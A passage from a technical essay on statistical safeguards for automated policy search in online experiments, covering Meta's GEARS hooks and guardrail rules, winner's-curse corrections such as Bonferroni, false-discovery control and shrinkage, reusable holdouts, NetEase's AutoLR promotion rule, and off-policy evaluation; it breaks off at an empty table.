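A feature at the binary limit keeps 70% of its gain after six months, while one at the quantile limit keeps 10%. Real policies with four segments should do better, because users probably move mostly to a neighbouring segment, which may have the same treatment.

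The result also depends on how much harm the wrong treatment does. If a mismatched user loses $h$ instead of gaining $g$, the remaining gain is $g(1-s) - hs$, which reaches zero when $s = g/(g+h)$. If the wrong treatment has no effect, 85% of the gain remains after a 15% shift. If it does three times as much harm as the right one does good, only 40% remains, and the gain reaches zero at a shift of 25%. A single limit for all policies doesn't account for this difference.

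The assumption that assignments never change matters most. *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019), a paper from LinkedIn, notes that a platform can choose how often to reassign treatments. For example, it might change a member's font size only once a year to keep the experience consistent. If a feed reassigned users daily, someone who became less active would soon get the treatment for less active users, and most mismatches would disappear.

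Under daily reassignment, the hook could reject good policies. For example, a policy that showed lighter posts to anyone who had already spent an hour in the app that day might work well every day, but it would probably have a high shift ratio because different people would qualify on different days.

Frequent reassignment helps only if people's reactions to a treatment depend on the current value of the feature. Activity may instead be a rough sign of a lasting preference, and moving people back and forth would then give some of them the wrong treatment. A treatment can also change the feature used to assign it. If it makes users more active, some will cross the boundary and receive a different treatment, which may make them less active again.

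### A session from request to recommendation

Meta published one session with the names removed. The request was to keep a gain in Metric 1 while removing a fall in Metric 2. GAS generated hundreds of policies from an experiment with about a billion users, and the Pareto filter kept 29. The language model then ran a command that applied a guardrail to Metric 2, which left 16.

The top policy split users by their engagement count over two days. GEARS looked up the feature's definition and found a shift ratio of 8%, below the 15% limit. The policy raised Metric 1 by 0.832% (±0.039) and changed Metric 2 by −0.026% (±0.034). The policy passed the hooks and became the recommendation.

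The policy kept 76% of the gain in Metric 1 that came from giving everyone the same treatment. The untargeted gain must therefore have been about 1.09%, and protecting Metric 2 reduced it by about 0.26 percentage points. Because the untargeted treatment raised Metric 1 overall, users who later drift into the wrong segment would not necessarily reduce the gain in Metric 1, so the formula $g(1-2s)$ does not apply. The greater danger is that Metric 2 falls again as the targeting becomes less accurate.

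A two-day count is a surprising choice for a stable feature, because many people use an app more on some days than on others. The shift ratio compares only two dates, so it misses a user who crosses the boundary every weekend but is on the original side on both dates. Measuring the segments weekly for six months would show how often users cross.

### Two guardrail rules

Yun and colleagues give two different rules for the guardrail. Write $\mu$ for the estimated change in the guardrail metric and $c$ for half the width of its 95% interval. In the description of the method, the command keeps policies for which

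$$\mu - c \ge 0$$

In the session, the condition is

$$\mu + c \ge 0$$

The first rule requires the whole interval to be at or above zero. The second only requires the interval to reach zero. The session's policy fails the first rule and passes the second, and so do all three of the policies that GEARS recommended in the case study:

| Policy | Guardrail estimate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
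| Session | −0.026% | −0.060% | +0.008% |
| Case study, first | −0.032% | −0.089% | +0.025% |
| Case study, second | −0.029% | −0.086% | +0.028% |
| Case study, third | −0.025% | −0.082% | +0.032% |

The first rule would reject nearly every harmless policy that did not also improve the guardrail metric. If a policy has no effect on that metric, the interval around its estimate lies entirely above zero only 2.5% of the time.

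The second rule has the opposite weakness, since it is easier to pass when the data are imprecise. With four times as many users and the same estimate, the session's interval would have narrowed to ±0.017 percentage points. Its upper end would have been −0.009%, and the policy would have failed. A policy that truly lowers the metric by 0.05% has about an 18% chance of passing at the session's precision and about a 60% chance at the case study's lower precision.

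Yun and colleagues conclude that the session's policy fully eliminated the guardrail violation, but the interval supports a weaker claim. The experiment detected no fall, and a fall of up to 0.06% remains plausible. Engineers can instead state the largest loss they would accept, known as a non-inferiority margin, and require the lower end of the interval to stay above it.

The guardrail is also less secure than the hooks. The default significance hook covers only the primary metric, although the session record also lists Metric 2 as neutral. The guardrail depends mainly on a command that the language model writes for each request, and the two published versions of that command would have led to opposite decisions on the same policy.

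A smaller inconsistency in the case study is that Yun and colleagues call the figures after the ± sign standard errors for the two original treatments but 95% intervals for the targeted policies. If the first label were right, the treatments' effects on Metric 1, −0.049% (±0.043) and +0.036% (±0.034), would each be only about one standard error from zero, and so not significant. The figures are similar in size in both places, so they are probably all half-widths of 95% intervals. Even then, the interval for the second effect only just excludes zero.

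### Stable users and changing effects

The shift ratio measures whether users stay in their segments, but a policy can lose its effect even if nobody changes segment. For example, the Instagram ranking term's effect on sessions faded within eight weeks. The term applied to everyone, so there was only one segment and the shift ratio would have been zero.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found signs of the same problem in two experiments with subscription discounts. Subscribers' features were distributed similarly in both, but the one offer the experiments shared, $4.99 for eight weeks, had a somewhat different effect over time in the second. The researchers attributed this to concept shift, a change in how people with given features respond to a treatment, and used only the newer experiment to design the policy for future subscribers. A single shared offer is modest evidence, but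 a check on user features alone would have missed the difference.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEA-Time* that an experiment's result generally depends on when it ran as well as on who took part. They developed two methods for extending a result to another time and applied them to a large archive of headline tests. The more precise method was systematically biased when the effect depended on how long ago the treatment had started. The other method, which repeats the trial at different times, followed the true effects more closely. For a targeted policy, repeating the trial would mean rerunning the experiment a few months later and checking whether each segment's treatment still works best for it, which neither of the GEARS hooks does.

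### The evidence that the hooks work

Yun and colleagues tested GEARS on 100 instructions, made by applying five types of request to 20 experiments. GEARS put a correct policy first for 94% of the instructions. The figure fell to 40% when they removed the ability to run code, and to 87% when they instead removed the stored expert knowledge about features and trade-offs. They never removed the hooks, so these tests don't measure what the hooks contribute.

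The benchmark could not have measured the hooks' value, because it defines the correct answer as the policy that best meets the request according to the recorded estimates, regardless of whether its gain would last. One of the five types of request is to maximise a single metric, for which the correct answer is the candidate with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is high partly by chance. A hook that rightly rejected that candidate as unstable would have lowered the score.

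The direct evidence comes from a single case. The researchers took four candidate policies from one randomised experiment and filtered out those they describe as high-variance. They followed the remaining policy for a month, and its gain held steady. They report no follow-up for the rejected policies, which might have done just as well. The hook also concerns users' movement between segments over six months. Relatively few users may change segment in the first month, so a policy with an unstable feature could easily pass a one-month test.

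A month is also a short time to judge retention. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. They report that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its long-term effect on daily active users. In one Facebook experiment, a random group of users got a feed with fewer of the terms that demote low-quality posts. They were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. The specialists thought such reversals were rare and occurred mainly in particular cases, including changes to content quality. The GEARS result is therefore reasonable evidence that the policy's effect was positive, but weak evidence about its eventual size.

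A better test would randomly assign users to policies that the hook accepted or rejected, then compare how much of each policy's gain remained after six months. Meta could do this with less effort by using past experiments that it happened to leave running.

The first version of the GEARS paper, from February 2026, described the hooks as enforcing statistical robustness and filtering out brittle policies that overfit short-term signals. The September workshop version specifies the two default checks, which cover only part of that claim. The shift ratio addresses one cause of brittleness, and the significance test noise in a single comparison. A policy that raised clicks for a month and then drove people away could pass both if its users stayed in their segments.

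### Results on nine surfaces

Meta has used GEARS on nine surfaces, its term for separate parts of its products such as a feed or a recommendations page. Yun and colleagues report these lifts, in per cent:

| Surface | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.089 | – |
| 4 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.042 | – | – |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
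| 7 | 0.0406 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.37 | – |
| 9 | – | 0.044 | 0.02 |

All 14 lifts are positive, and at Meta's scale even a tenth of a per cent can be valuable. But the paper gives no confidence intervals for them, so readers cannot tell which are distinguishable from zero. The narrowest interval elsewhere in the paper is ±0.034, and three of the lifts (0.011%, 0.017% and 0.02%) are smaller than that. These three could still be significant if Meta measured them more precisely. For the smallest, this would take nearly ten times as many users as an interval of ±0.034 does, or a metric that varies less between users.

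A dash means the metric did not apply to the surface or was not the main target there. The results therefore do not show whether a policy harmed a metric it was not meant to improve. Yun and colleagues do not state how long the measurements lasted, or whether they came from new experiments or from the ones GEARS had used to choose the policies. If they came from those earlier experiments, the winner's curse would have inflated them.

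## Correcting for the number of policies tried

The significance hook in GEARS applies a test designed for a single policy to the best of several hundred. A 95% interval is reliable only if engineers choose the policy before they see the data. When a program picks the policy with the highest estimate, that estimate is biased upward (the winner's curse), and its interval can miss the true effect almost every time.

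### Three hundred useless policies

Suppose that a search scores 300 candidates, none of which has any effect. Their errors are independent, with a standard error of 0.02%, about the precision of the GEARS session that Meta published. Each candidate has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than the current policy, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.975^{300} \approx 0.9995$$

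If 300 candidate policies have no true effect and each measured lift has a standard error of 0.02%, an average of 7.5 will have 95% confidence intervals entirely above zero. The highest of 300 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.88, so the best candidate shows an average lift of about 2.88 × 0.02% = 0.058%, with an interval from 0.019% to 0.097%. An engineer who saw only this candidate would conclude that it works. The winner's interval would contain the true effect in only about one in 2,000 such searches.

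| Useless candidates | Average lift of the best | Chance of at least one false gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.031% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.050% | 92% |
| 300 | 0.058% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.065% | almost 100% |

Noise can also hide a good policy. If one of the 300 candidates has a true lift of 0.04%, it comes first only about 21% of the time, because at least one of the other 299 usually has a higher estimate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two errors in the winner's estimate. The selective winner's curse is the estimate minus the winner's own true effect. The global winner's curse is the estimate minus the true effect of the best policy available. The difference between them is the regret, which is the lift the company loses by releasing the wrong policy. If a candidate with no true effect wins with an estimate of 0.058%, the selective curse is 0.058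 percentage points, the global curse is 0.018 and the regret is 0.04. Lowering the winner's estimate makes the forecast more accurate but cannot reduce the regret unless it also changes which policy wins.

The overstatement is easy to find in real data. In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019) randomly split the users in each of 1,026 experiments into two halves, as if each experiment had run twice. They selected the 168 experiments that looked promising in the first half. The effects were generally smaller in the second half, which was not used to select them. The shrinkage was greater in experiments with fewer than 20 million users, while the largest effects barely shrank.

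In the GEARS case study, the top policy's lift of 0.350% is about 7.5 standard errors from zero, which is too far to be explained by picking the luckiest of hundreds of policies. The size of the lift is less certain. If 300 policies had been equally good and their errors independent, the top policy's measured lift would have exceeded its true lift by about 0.135 percentage points, more than a third of the reported figure. The actual overstatement is probably smaller, since neither condition held.

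### Policies that share users

Candidate policies from one experiment share users, so the errors in their estimates are correlated. When several treatments use the same control group and all groups are the same size, half of the variance in each estimate comes from the control group, so any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5. If the control group happens to be unusually inactive, every treatment looks better than it is. The correlation is higher between policies that also give the same treatment to some of the same segments.

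For 300 useless candidates with a correlation of 0.5, the average lift of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it from 0.058% to 0.041%. The chance of at least one false gain falls from nearly 100% to about 54%. The average number of false gains stays at 7.5, so they are concentrated in fewer searches. Nearly half of the searches produce none, and the rest produce 14 on average. Several policies may therefore look good in one experiment because of the same random error. The three policies that GEARS recommended in the case study had almost identical lifts, but they drew on the same users, so their agreement is weak evidence that the gains are real.

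Policies with no chance of winning add little to the winner's curse. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) considers effects that fall into two clusters. As the clusters move apart, the selection bias in each comes to depend only on the estimates within it. A search that tries 10,000 policies, most of them clearly bad, may therefore overstate the winner's performance no more than a search that tries only the few hundred contenders.

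### Bonferroni and false-discovery control

The simplest remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each candidate. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate $\alpha$ by the number of candidates $m$ and accepts a policy if its p-value, the chance of a result at least this good when the policy has no effect, satisfies

$$p \le \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

With a total error rate of 2.5% and 300 candidates, the limit for each candidate is 0.0083%. A candidate's lift must then reach 3.77 standard errors, or 0.075%, instead of 0.039%. This keeps the chance of any false gain at or below 2.5%, however the errors are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when the correlation is high. The threshold rises slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 0.099% for the 62,500 policies that come from splitting a hundred features into quarters.

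The count $m$ must include every policy that the program compared. In the GEARS session, hundreds of candidates were narrowed to 29 and then to 16, so correcting for only 16 would ignore most of the selection.

The Bonferroni correction makes the test reject more good policies. A policy with a true lift of 0.06% has an 85% chance of passing the uncorrected test but a 22% chance of passing the corrected one. Raising that chance back to 85% takes about 2.6 times as many users.

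False-discovery control is more lenient. It limits the average share of accepted policies that are useless, instead of the chance of accepting any. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share, such as 5%. It then accepts the $k$ policies with the smallest p-values. Xie, Chen and Shi (2018), in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper from Snap, brought this kind of control to the search for segments that react differently from the average user.

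The rules differ greatly in what they let through. Suppose that 30 of the 300 candidates have a true lift of 0.06% and the other 270 have none, with the same standard error as before:

| Rule | Lift needed | Good policies accepted, of 30 | Useless policies accepted, of 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.039% | 25.5 | 6.8 |
| False-discovery control at 5% | about 0.055% | 18 | 0.9 |
| Bonferroni | 0.075% | 6.7 | 0.02 |

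False-discovery control suits a team that wants a shortlist, but it suits automated search less well because an optimiser tends to produce many near-copies of a good policy. Each copy that passes loosens the limit for the others. A lone winner among 300 policies needs a p-value below 0.017%, but the thirtieth policy on a list of 30 needs only 0.5%. A useless policy can therefore be accepted because 29 versions of the same real improvement were. When policies' results are correlated, the share of accepted policies that are useless can average 5% across many experiments and still be more than half in some of them.

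### Shrinkage toward past results

Instead of raising the threshold, analysts can lower the estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the winner's curse in 2006 under the name "optimizer's curse". Their remedy, as Berman and colleagues describe it, is a weighted average of the measured lift $x$ and a prior mean $\mu_0$, the lift one would expect before the experiment:

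$$\hat{v} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\mu_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard error and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true effects among comparable policies. If $\mu_0$ is zero and $s$ and $\tau$ are both 0.02%, then $\alpha$ is one half and a measured lift of 0.058% shrinks to an estimate of 0.029%.

Companies can estimate $\tau$ from past experiments or from the candidates themselves. The variance of the measured lifts should be about $\tau^2 + s^2$. In the example with 300 useless policies, the variance would be about $s^2$, so the estimate of $\tau$ would be close to zero and the correction would remove nearly all of the winner's apparent lift.

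Shrinkage needs no extra users, and it can change the winner when some estimates are more precise than others. Suppose policy A has an estimated lift of 0.10% with a standard error of 0.05%, policy B has an estimated lift of 0.08% with a standard error of 0.02%, and $\tau$ is 0.03%. After shrinkage, A's lift is 0.026% and B's is 0.055%. When all the standard errors are equal, the order stays the same, so shrinkage does not reduce regret.

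The correction can be large. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a note from Amazon, gives the average overstatement for a feature with true effect $\theta$ that a company launches only if its estimate exceeds $k$:

$$\text{overstatement} = s\,\frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{k-\theta}{s}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With a standard error of 0.02% and a launch threshold of 0.039%, a useless feature that passes looks 0.047 percentage points too good. A feature with a true lift of 0.04% looks 0.015 points too good, and one with 0.08% only 0.001 points. The curse therefore does most damage when experiments are too small for the effects they are meant to detect.

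When Kessler applied shrinkage to features that met a standard launch rule at Amazon in 2023, their estimated combined impact on an engagement metric fell by nearly 60%. One product group kept 58% of its original total and another kept 20%, so a company that funds teams according to unadjusted results may fund the wrong ones. Kessler did not repeat the experiments, so the smaller total depends on the assumption that true effects follow a normal distribution. In simulations, shrinkage reduced the bias unless the company had understated the variance of true effects by a factor of more than four.

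In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) took 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on different samples and measured how far each estimate was from the repeat result. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and their hybrid method reduced it by 21%. The repeat results are also noisy, so even a perfect estimate would have shown some error.

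The hybrid method replaces $\tau^2$ in the weight with $(x^2 + \tau^2)/4$ when the prior mean is zero. It shrinks small estimates heavily and large ones hardly at all, which preserves the estimates for rare breakthroughs but also those for very lucky policies. If past experiments had shown almost no real effects, ordinary shrinkage would reduce the estimate for the best of 300 useless candidates from 0.058% to nearly zero, but the hybrid formula would leave it at about 0.039%. The method works well for Meta's separate experiments, but that is little reason to trust it on the winner of an automated search.

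With a correct prior, shrinkage removes the selection bias on average, without a count of the candidates. Mudd and colleagues explain that shrinkage is enough if a company tests many different changes and reports the ones that pass. If it tests one change repeatedly and uses only the tests that passed, it needs a further correction, because those tests differ only by noise. The prior can also be wrong for a new source of ideas. Deng and colleagues note that experimenters sometimes doubt whether past experiments represent a new feature. That doubt is stronger when engineers wrote the old candidates and an agent wrote the new ones.

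### Correcting the total of many launches

A company may care less about any one policy than about the year's combined gain. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, addressed this problem at Airbnb. Their correction, as Deng and colleagues describe it, estimates the expected contribution of luck from each experiment and subtracts the sum from the total. For launches that require a lift above $k_i$, the sum is

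$$\sum_i s_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{k_i - x_i}{s_i}\right)$$

The correction covers every experiment, including those that failed, because each had some chance of passing by luck before the results came in. It therefore applies to the total and cannot show how much of any single launch's result was due to luck.

The formula is only approximate because it uses the measured lift $x_i$ in place of the unknown true lift. In the example with 300 useless candidates, the policies that pass have a combined apparent lift of about 0.35%, all due to chance, but the formula subtracts about 0.65% on average, which is too much. It subtracts too little for policies whose true lift is right at the launch threshold. These errors may partly cancel when a company's policies have a mixture of effects, but this is not guaranteed.

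A holdback group, made up of users who stay on the old version, provides a direct check. Comparing these users with everyone else measures the combined effect of the launched changes, including any interference between them. This comparison was not chosen for its high result, so selection does not inflate it. The correction has worked if the corrected total is close to the measured difference and the uncorrected total is well above it. However, some users go without the improvements, and the comparison takes months.

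### Splitting the data and running a fresh experiment

In honest sample splitting, analysts choose a policy using one random half of the users and estimate its effect using the other half, much as Meta's earlier decision-tree system did for segments. The estimate from the second half is unbiased, so its 95% interval should cover the true effect 95% of the time.

This matters most for segment policies, which involve many choices. Suppose a program splits one feature into quarters and gives each quarter either the current policy or one of four treatments that have no effect, whichever scores best. In each quarter, it is picking the highest of five equally good groups. If the comparison between two groups in a quarter has a standard error of 0.04%, the policy's apparent lift averages 0.033%. This false gain comes from a single feature, and choosing among features would add to it. In an honest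 split, the program makes all these choices, including the feature and any boundaries, using only the first half of the data. The policy's measured lift in the second half then averages zero.

Splitting the users makes it harder both to choose the best policy and to estimate its lift. With half the users, a standard error of 0.02% becomes 0.028%. The policy with a true lift of 0.04% comes first among 300 only about 9% of the time, compared with 21% when the search uses everyone. Cross-fitting recovers some of the precision by swapping the roles of the halves and averaging the two results. However, the two searches may select different policies, and the average is then not an estimate of either policy's lift.

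Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulations based on an A/B testing platform, with between two and ten treatments. Cross-fitting had the least bias, and shrinkage had the lowest average squared error. For choosing a treatment, taking the highest uncorrected estimate from all the data did at least as well as any other method. Using more data makes a program more likely to find the best policy, and this also applies to a search over hundreds of policies, although that is well beyond the range they simulated.

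A company can follow this advice by choosing a policy with all the existing data and then estimating its effect in a new experiment. The search engine teams that Kohavi and colleagues described did this when they reran every positive result. Only one policy enters the new experiment, so an ordinary 95% interval is valid, and a chosen policy with no real effect has a 2.5% chance of passing. The new experiment also covers different weeks, whereas an unusual event during a split experiment affects both halves.

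The fresh experiment uses traffic and takes time, and it cannot identify a good policy that the search ranked too low to be retested. If the company retests the top ten candidates instead of only the top one, the policy worth 0.04% is among them more than half the time. With groups of the same size, this takes eleven groups instead of two, and the company must correct for ten comparisons. A single experiment also has to run to its planned end, because stopping as soon as the result looks good favours lucky results.

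### How held-out data wears out

Most candidate policies never reach a live experiment. The search scores them on held-out data, usually hundreds on the same data, so the best score tends to overstate that policy's true performance (the winner's curse). The overstatement can be much larger when the search uses each score to choose later candidates.

Suppose that a program must predict which of 10,000 held-out users will return, when exactly half of them do. It creates 1,000 rules that guess by tossing a coin for each user. The best single rule scores about 51.6% by luck. But the program can reverse every rule that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote is right for about 60% of the held-out users and 50% of new ones, because the program learns a little about the held-out answers from each score and the vote combines all of it. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000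 tests would not help, because the program could have built any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different votes, depending on the scores.

An agent unintentionally does something similar when it reads which changes scored well and combines them. Two methods from 2015 limit what each score reveals.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout. It places an evaluator between the search and the held-out data, and works as follows:

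1. The search submits a candidate, and the evaluator scores it on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. The evaluator compares the gap between the scores with a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, the evaluator returns the training score. The search learns only that the two datasets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the evaluator returns the held-out score with random noise added. It also takes one unit from a fixed budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
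5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering and the company needs new held-out data.

With a threshold of 0.02, for example, a candidate that scores 0.71 in training and 0.70 on the held-out data gets a reported score of 0.71. One that scores 0.75 in training and 0.69 on the held-out data gets a reported score near 0.69 and uses up part of the budget. The search can make a very large number of queries as long as few of them expose overfitting.

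Large ranking models usually score better on their training data than on held-out data, whatever their quality, which would exhaust the budget quickly. A company could avoid this by replacing the training score with a score on a second dataset that the search may use freely. The noise is a harder problem because gains in ranking are often about 0.001. The noise has to be smaller than that, which requires a great deal of held-out data.

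Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a fixed step, and it rounds that score to the nearest step. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a step of 0.01 and a starting score of 0.70, a series of submissions would go like this:

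| Actual held-out score | Gain over the reported best | Score the search sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.705 | 0.005 | 0.70 |
| 0.713 | 0.013 | 0.71 |
| 0.715 | 0.005 | 0.71 |
| 0.698 | −0.012 | 0.71 |
| 0.724 | 0.014 | 0.72 |

The Ladder would mostly prevent the voting trick. Nearly all the coin-tossing rules score within one percentage point of 50%, so the program would get the same number each time and could not identify which rules to reverse. Blum and Hardt also described a version that sets the step automatically from the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best one.

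The drawback is that the search can't detect small improvements. An agent that finds a real gain of half a step sees no change in its score and may abandon the idea. Neither method helps if the agent can read the held-out data, or if users have changed since the company recorded it.

### The moving baseline in AutoLR

AutoLR, NetEase's search system, has a promotion rule much like the Ladder's. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between a candidate's offline score and the baseline's. For a candidate that satisfies the guardrails, the decision is

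$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{keep} & \text{if } \Delta \ge \tau_{\text{keep}}\\ \text{pack} & \text{if } \tau_{\text{pack}} \le \Delta < \tau_{\text{keep}}\\ \text{discard} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Packing a candidate only sets it aside, while keeping it changes the code on which the system builds every later candidate. Zhang and colleagues point out that keeping a candidate is a stronger step than the Ladder's, which only updates a score.

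The archive of 1,586 evaluations did not always record which threshold had applied, so Zhang and colleagues compared all the results with a common floor of 0.001:

| | Single- and two-column feed | Immersive-video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of $\Delta$ | 0.001257 | 0.001201 |
| Share at or above the 0.001 floor | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Kept | 3.82% | 5.03% |
| Packed | 12.58% | 7.35% |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the results. The floor is slightly smaller than that width, so some candidates may have crossed it by luck. The range alone doesn't show how many, because it combines real differences between candidates with the variation that would appear if the system trained and tested the same candidate twice.

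AutoLR's code included an option to deal with this variation. With $\hat\sigma$ as the estimated run-to-run variation and $\lambda$ as a multiplier that the engineers choose, the threshold becomes

$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\text{keep}},\ \lambda\hat{\sigma})$$

But the engineers had disabled noise calibration in the configuration that Zhang and colleagues examined, so the system had no usable $\hat\sigma$. It fell back on the fixed threshold, which let a single run change the baseline.

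Zhang and colleagues call this danger the KEEP ratchet. A candidate that scores well by chance becomes the baseline, the system builds on it, and the record shows steady progress that may not be real. They did no repeat runs, so they could not estimate how often candidates were falsely promoted.

The keep rates are weak evidence of real improvement, as a calculation with invented figures shows. If every candidate were useless and the noise in $\Delta$ had a standard deviation of 0.0006, then 4.8% of candidates would cross the 0.001 floor, almost the same share as in the first feed. If the system also measured the baseline afresh for each comparison, it would keep about 48 of 1,000 useless candidates, each with an apparent gain of about 0.00125. The logged gains would total 0.06, but the model would be no better than at the start.

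If a system instead stores the winning score and compares later candidates with it, one lucky candidate might leave the stored score 0.00125 above its true level. The next candidate must then score 0.00225 above that true level to be kept. If the noise in a single score is also 0.0006, a candidate with no real gain has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of passing, so false improvements almost stop. But the chance of keeping a candidate with a real gain of 0.001 falls from 50% to about 2%, and there appear to be no more improvements to find.

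The gains in the nine launch reviews suggest that some of AutoLR's changes were real improvements. But the reviews cannot show what share of the kept candidates was useful, because engineers chose which packages to test and the archive does not fully link those packages to the offline candidates. Engineers also decided what went live, so the more immediate harm from a false promotion was wasted searching.

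### How strict the correction should be

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a candidate a second time under the same conditions before making it the baseline, and promoting no candidate if the system lacks an estimate of the noise. They did not test either safeguard. The second run seems to add little work, because only the few candidates that pass the first need one, but the right threshold for it is less obvious.

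Consider another invented search with 1,000 candidates. Of these, 900 lower the true score by 0.0005, 80 do nothing and 20 raise it by 0.001. The noise is again 0.0006, the system measures the baseline afresh each time, and the effects of kept candidates add up. On average, the results would be:

| Rule for keeping a candidate | Kept | Real improvements among them | True change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
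| One run of at least 0.001 | 19.4 | 10.0 | +0.0072 |
| Second run of at least 0.001 as well | 5.2 | 5.0 | +0.0050 |
| Second run of at least 0.0005 | 9.0 | 8.0 | +0.0078 |

With one run, nearly half of the kept candidates are useless or harmful, and the logged gains total about 0.026, some 3.6 times the true gain. The strict second run removes almost all of these mistakes, but it also rejects half of the real improvements that passed the first run, so the model ends up worse than with no second run. The milder rule rejects most of the mistakes and produces the best model. The strict rule could produce the best model if there were more harmful candidates or each did more harm.

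The best threshold therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Releasing a policy with no effect doesn't harm users, though it adds code to maintain and credits a team with a gain that does not exist. Releasing a harmful policy is worse, as is adopting it as the baseline for hundreds of later candidates. A team can reasonably use a low standard of evidence to choose candidates for another test and a higher one for full release. Applying Bonferroni at the first stage will discard many good policies that a second test could have confirmed.

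*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that a company repeats the original mistake if it replays its past experiments under several promotion rules and adopts the rule with the highest total gain. Scoring a rule on the same results used to choose its policies rewards it for picking lucky ones, and this bias remains even with an infinite number of past experiments. A fairer comparison would use half of the users in each experiment to choose policies under each rule and the other half to score those choices.

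## Testing robustness on recorded data

Correcting for the number of candidates removes luck from a score, but the score can still be biased. A search usually scores candidates on recorded data, which show how people reacted to what the current policy showed them, and a candidate would have shown them something else. Engineers can partly correct for this by reweighting the records, then repeat the test under changed conditions to see whether the gain holds.

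### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. It requires the old policy to choose partly at random, and the company to log the probability of each choice, known as its propensity. Suppose the old policy $\mu$ chose item $a_i$ in situation $x_i$, with result $r_i$, such as a click. The inverse-propensity estimate of the value of a new policy $\pi$ is

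$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

A record counts for more if the new policy would make that choice more often than the old one did. In an invented example, a page has one slot for either an article or a video. The current policy shows the article 90% of the time, and a candidate would show each half the time. The log covers 1,000 visits:

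| | Times shown | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 900 | 90 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 50 |
| Video | 100 | 20 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 100 |

The weighted clicks add up to 150, so the estimate for the candidate is 15%, compared with 11% for the current policy.

Policies that assign treatments by segment are easy to evaluate on recorded data if a randomised experiment has already included every treatment. With five equal groups, users who received the treatment that the policy would assign have a weight of 5, and all other users have a weight of zero.

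A feed that sorts posts by a fixed formula is much harder to evaluate, because nothing in the ordering is random and the log therefore has no data on other orders. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that if the old policy never tries some options, a method that learns from its log can choose badly however long the log is. Adding some randomness only partly solves the problem, because there are about 5 × 10²⁴ ways to fill ten places from 300 posts, and almost none of them will ever appear. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023) therefore compares policies by how much exposure they give each item, instead of by exact lists.

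### Rare choices and the effective sample size

The estimate becomes unreliable when the candidate favours something that the current policy rarely did. In the example, each video click counts five times, so four extra clicks by chance would raise the estimate by two percentage points. Engineers often measure the problem with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

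This equals the number of records if all the weights are equal, and it falls as a few records come to dominate. For the same candidate and 1,000 visits, the results depend on how often the current policy showed the video:

| Current policy shows the video | Weight of a video record | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 | 1.1 points | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.2 points | 360 |
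| 1% | 50 | 7.1 points | 40 |

In the last row, ten visits carry half of the total weight.

The effective sample size can be high even when the log lacks some of the candidate's choices. If the current policy never showed the video, every record would have a weight of 0.5 and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. The estimate would be 5% instead of 15%, because half of what the candidate does would be missing from the log. The average weight reveals the problem, since it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026), a method for choosing among recommender policies, reports the share of a candidate's choices that the log does not cover, along with the effective sample size and the largest weight. Coverage matters especially when a change affects the first stage of a recommender, which picks the few hundred items that the ranker can choose from, because a new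 first stage may bring in items that nobody has seen before.

### Clipping and the doubly robust form

Clipping limits every weight to a maximum, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. In the example with the video shown 10% of the time, the average results are:

| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
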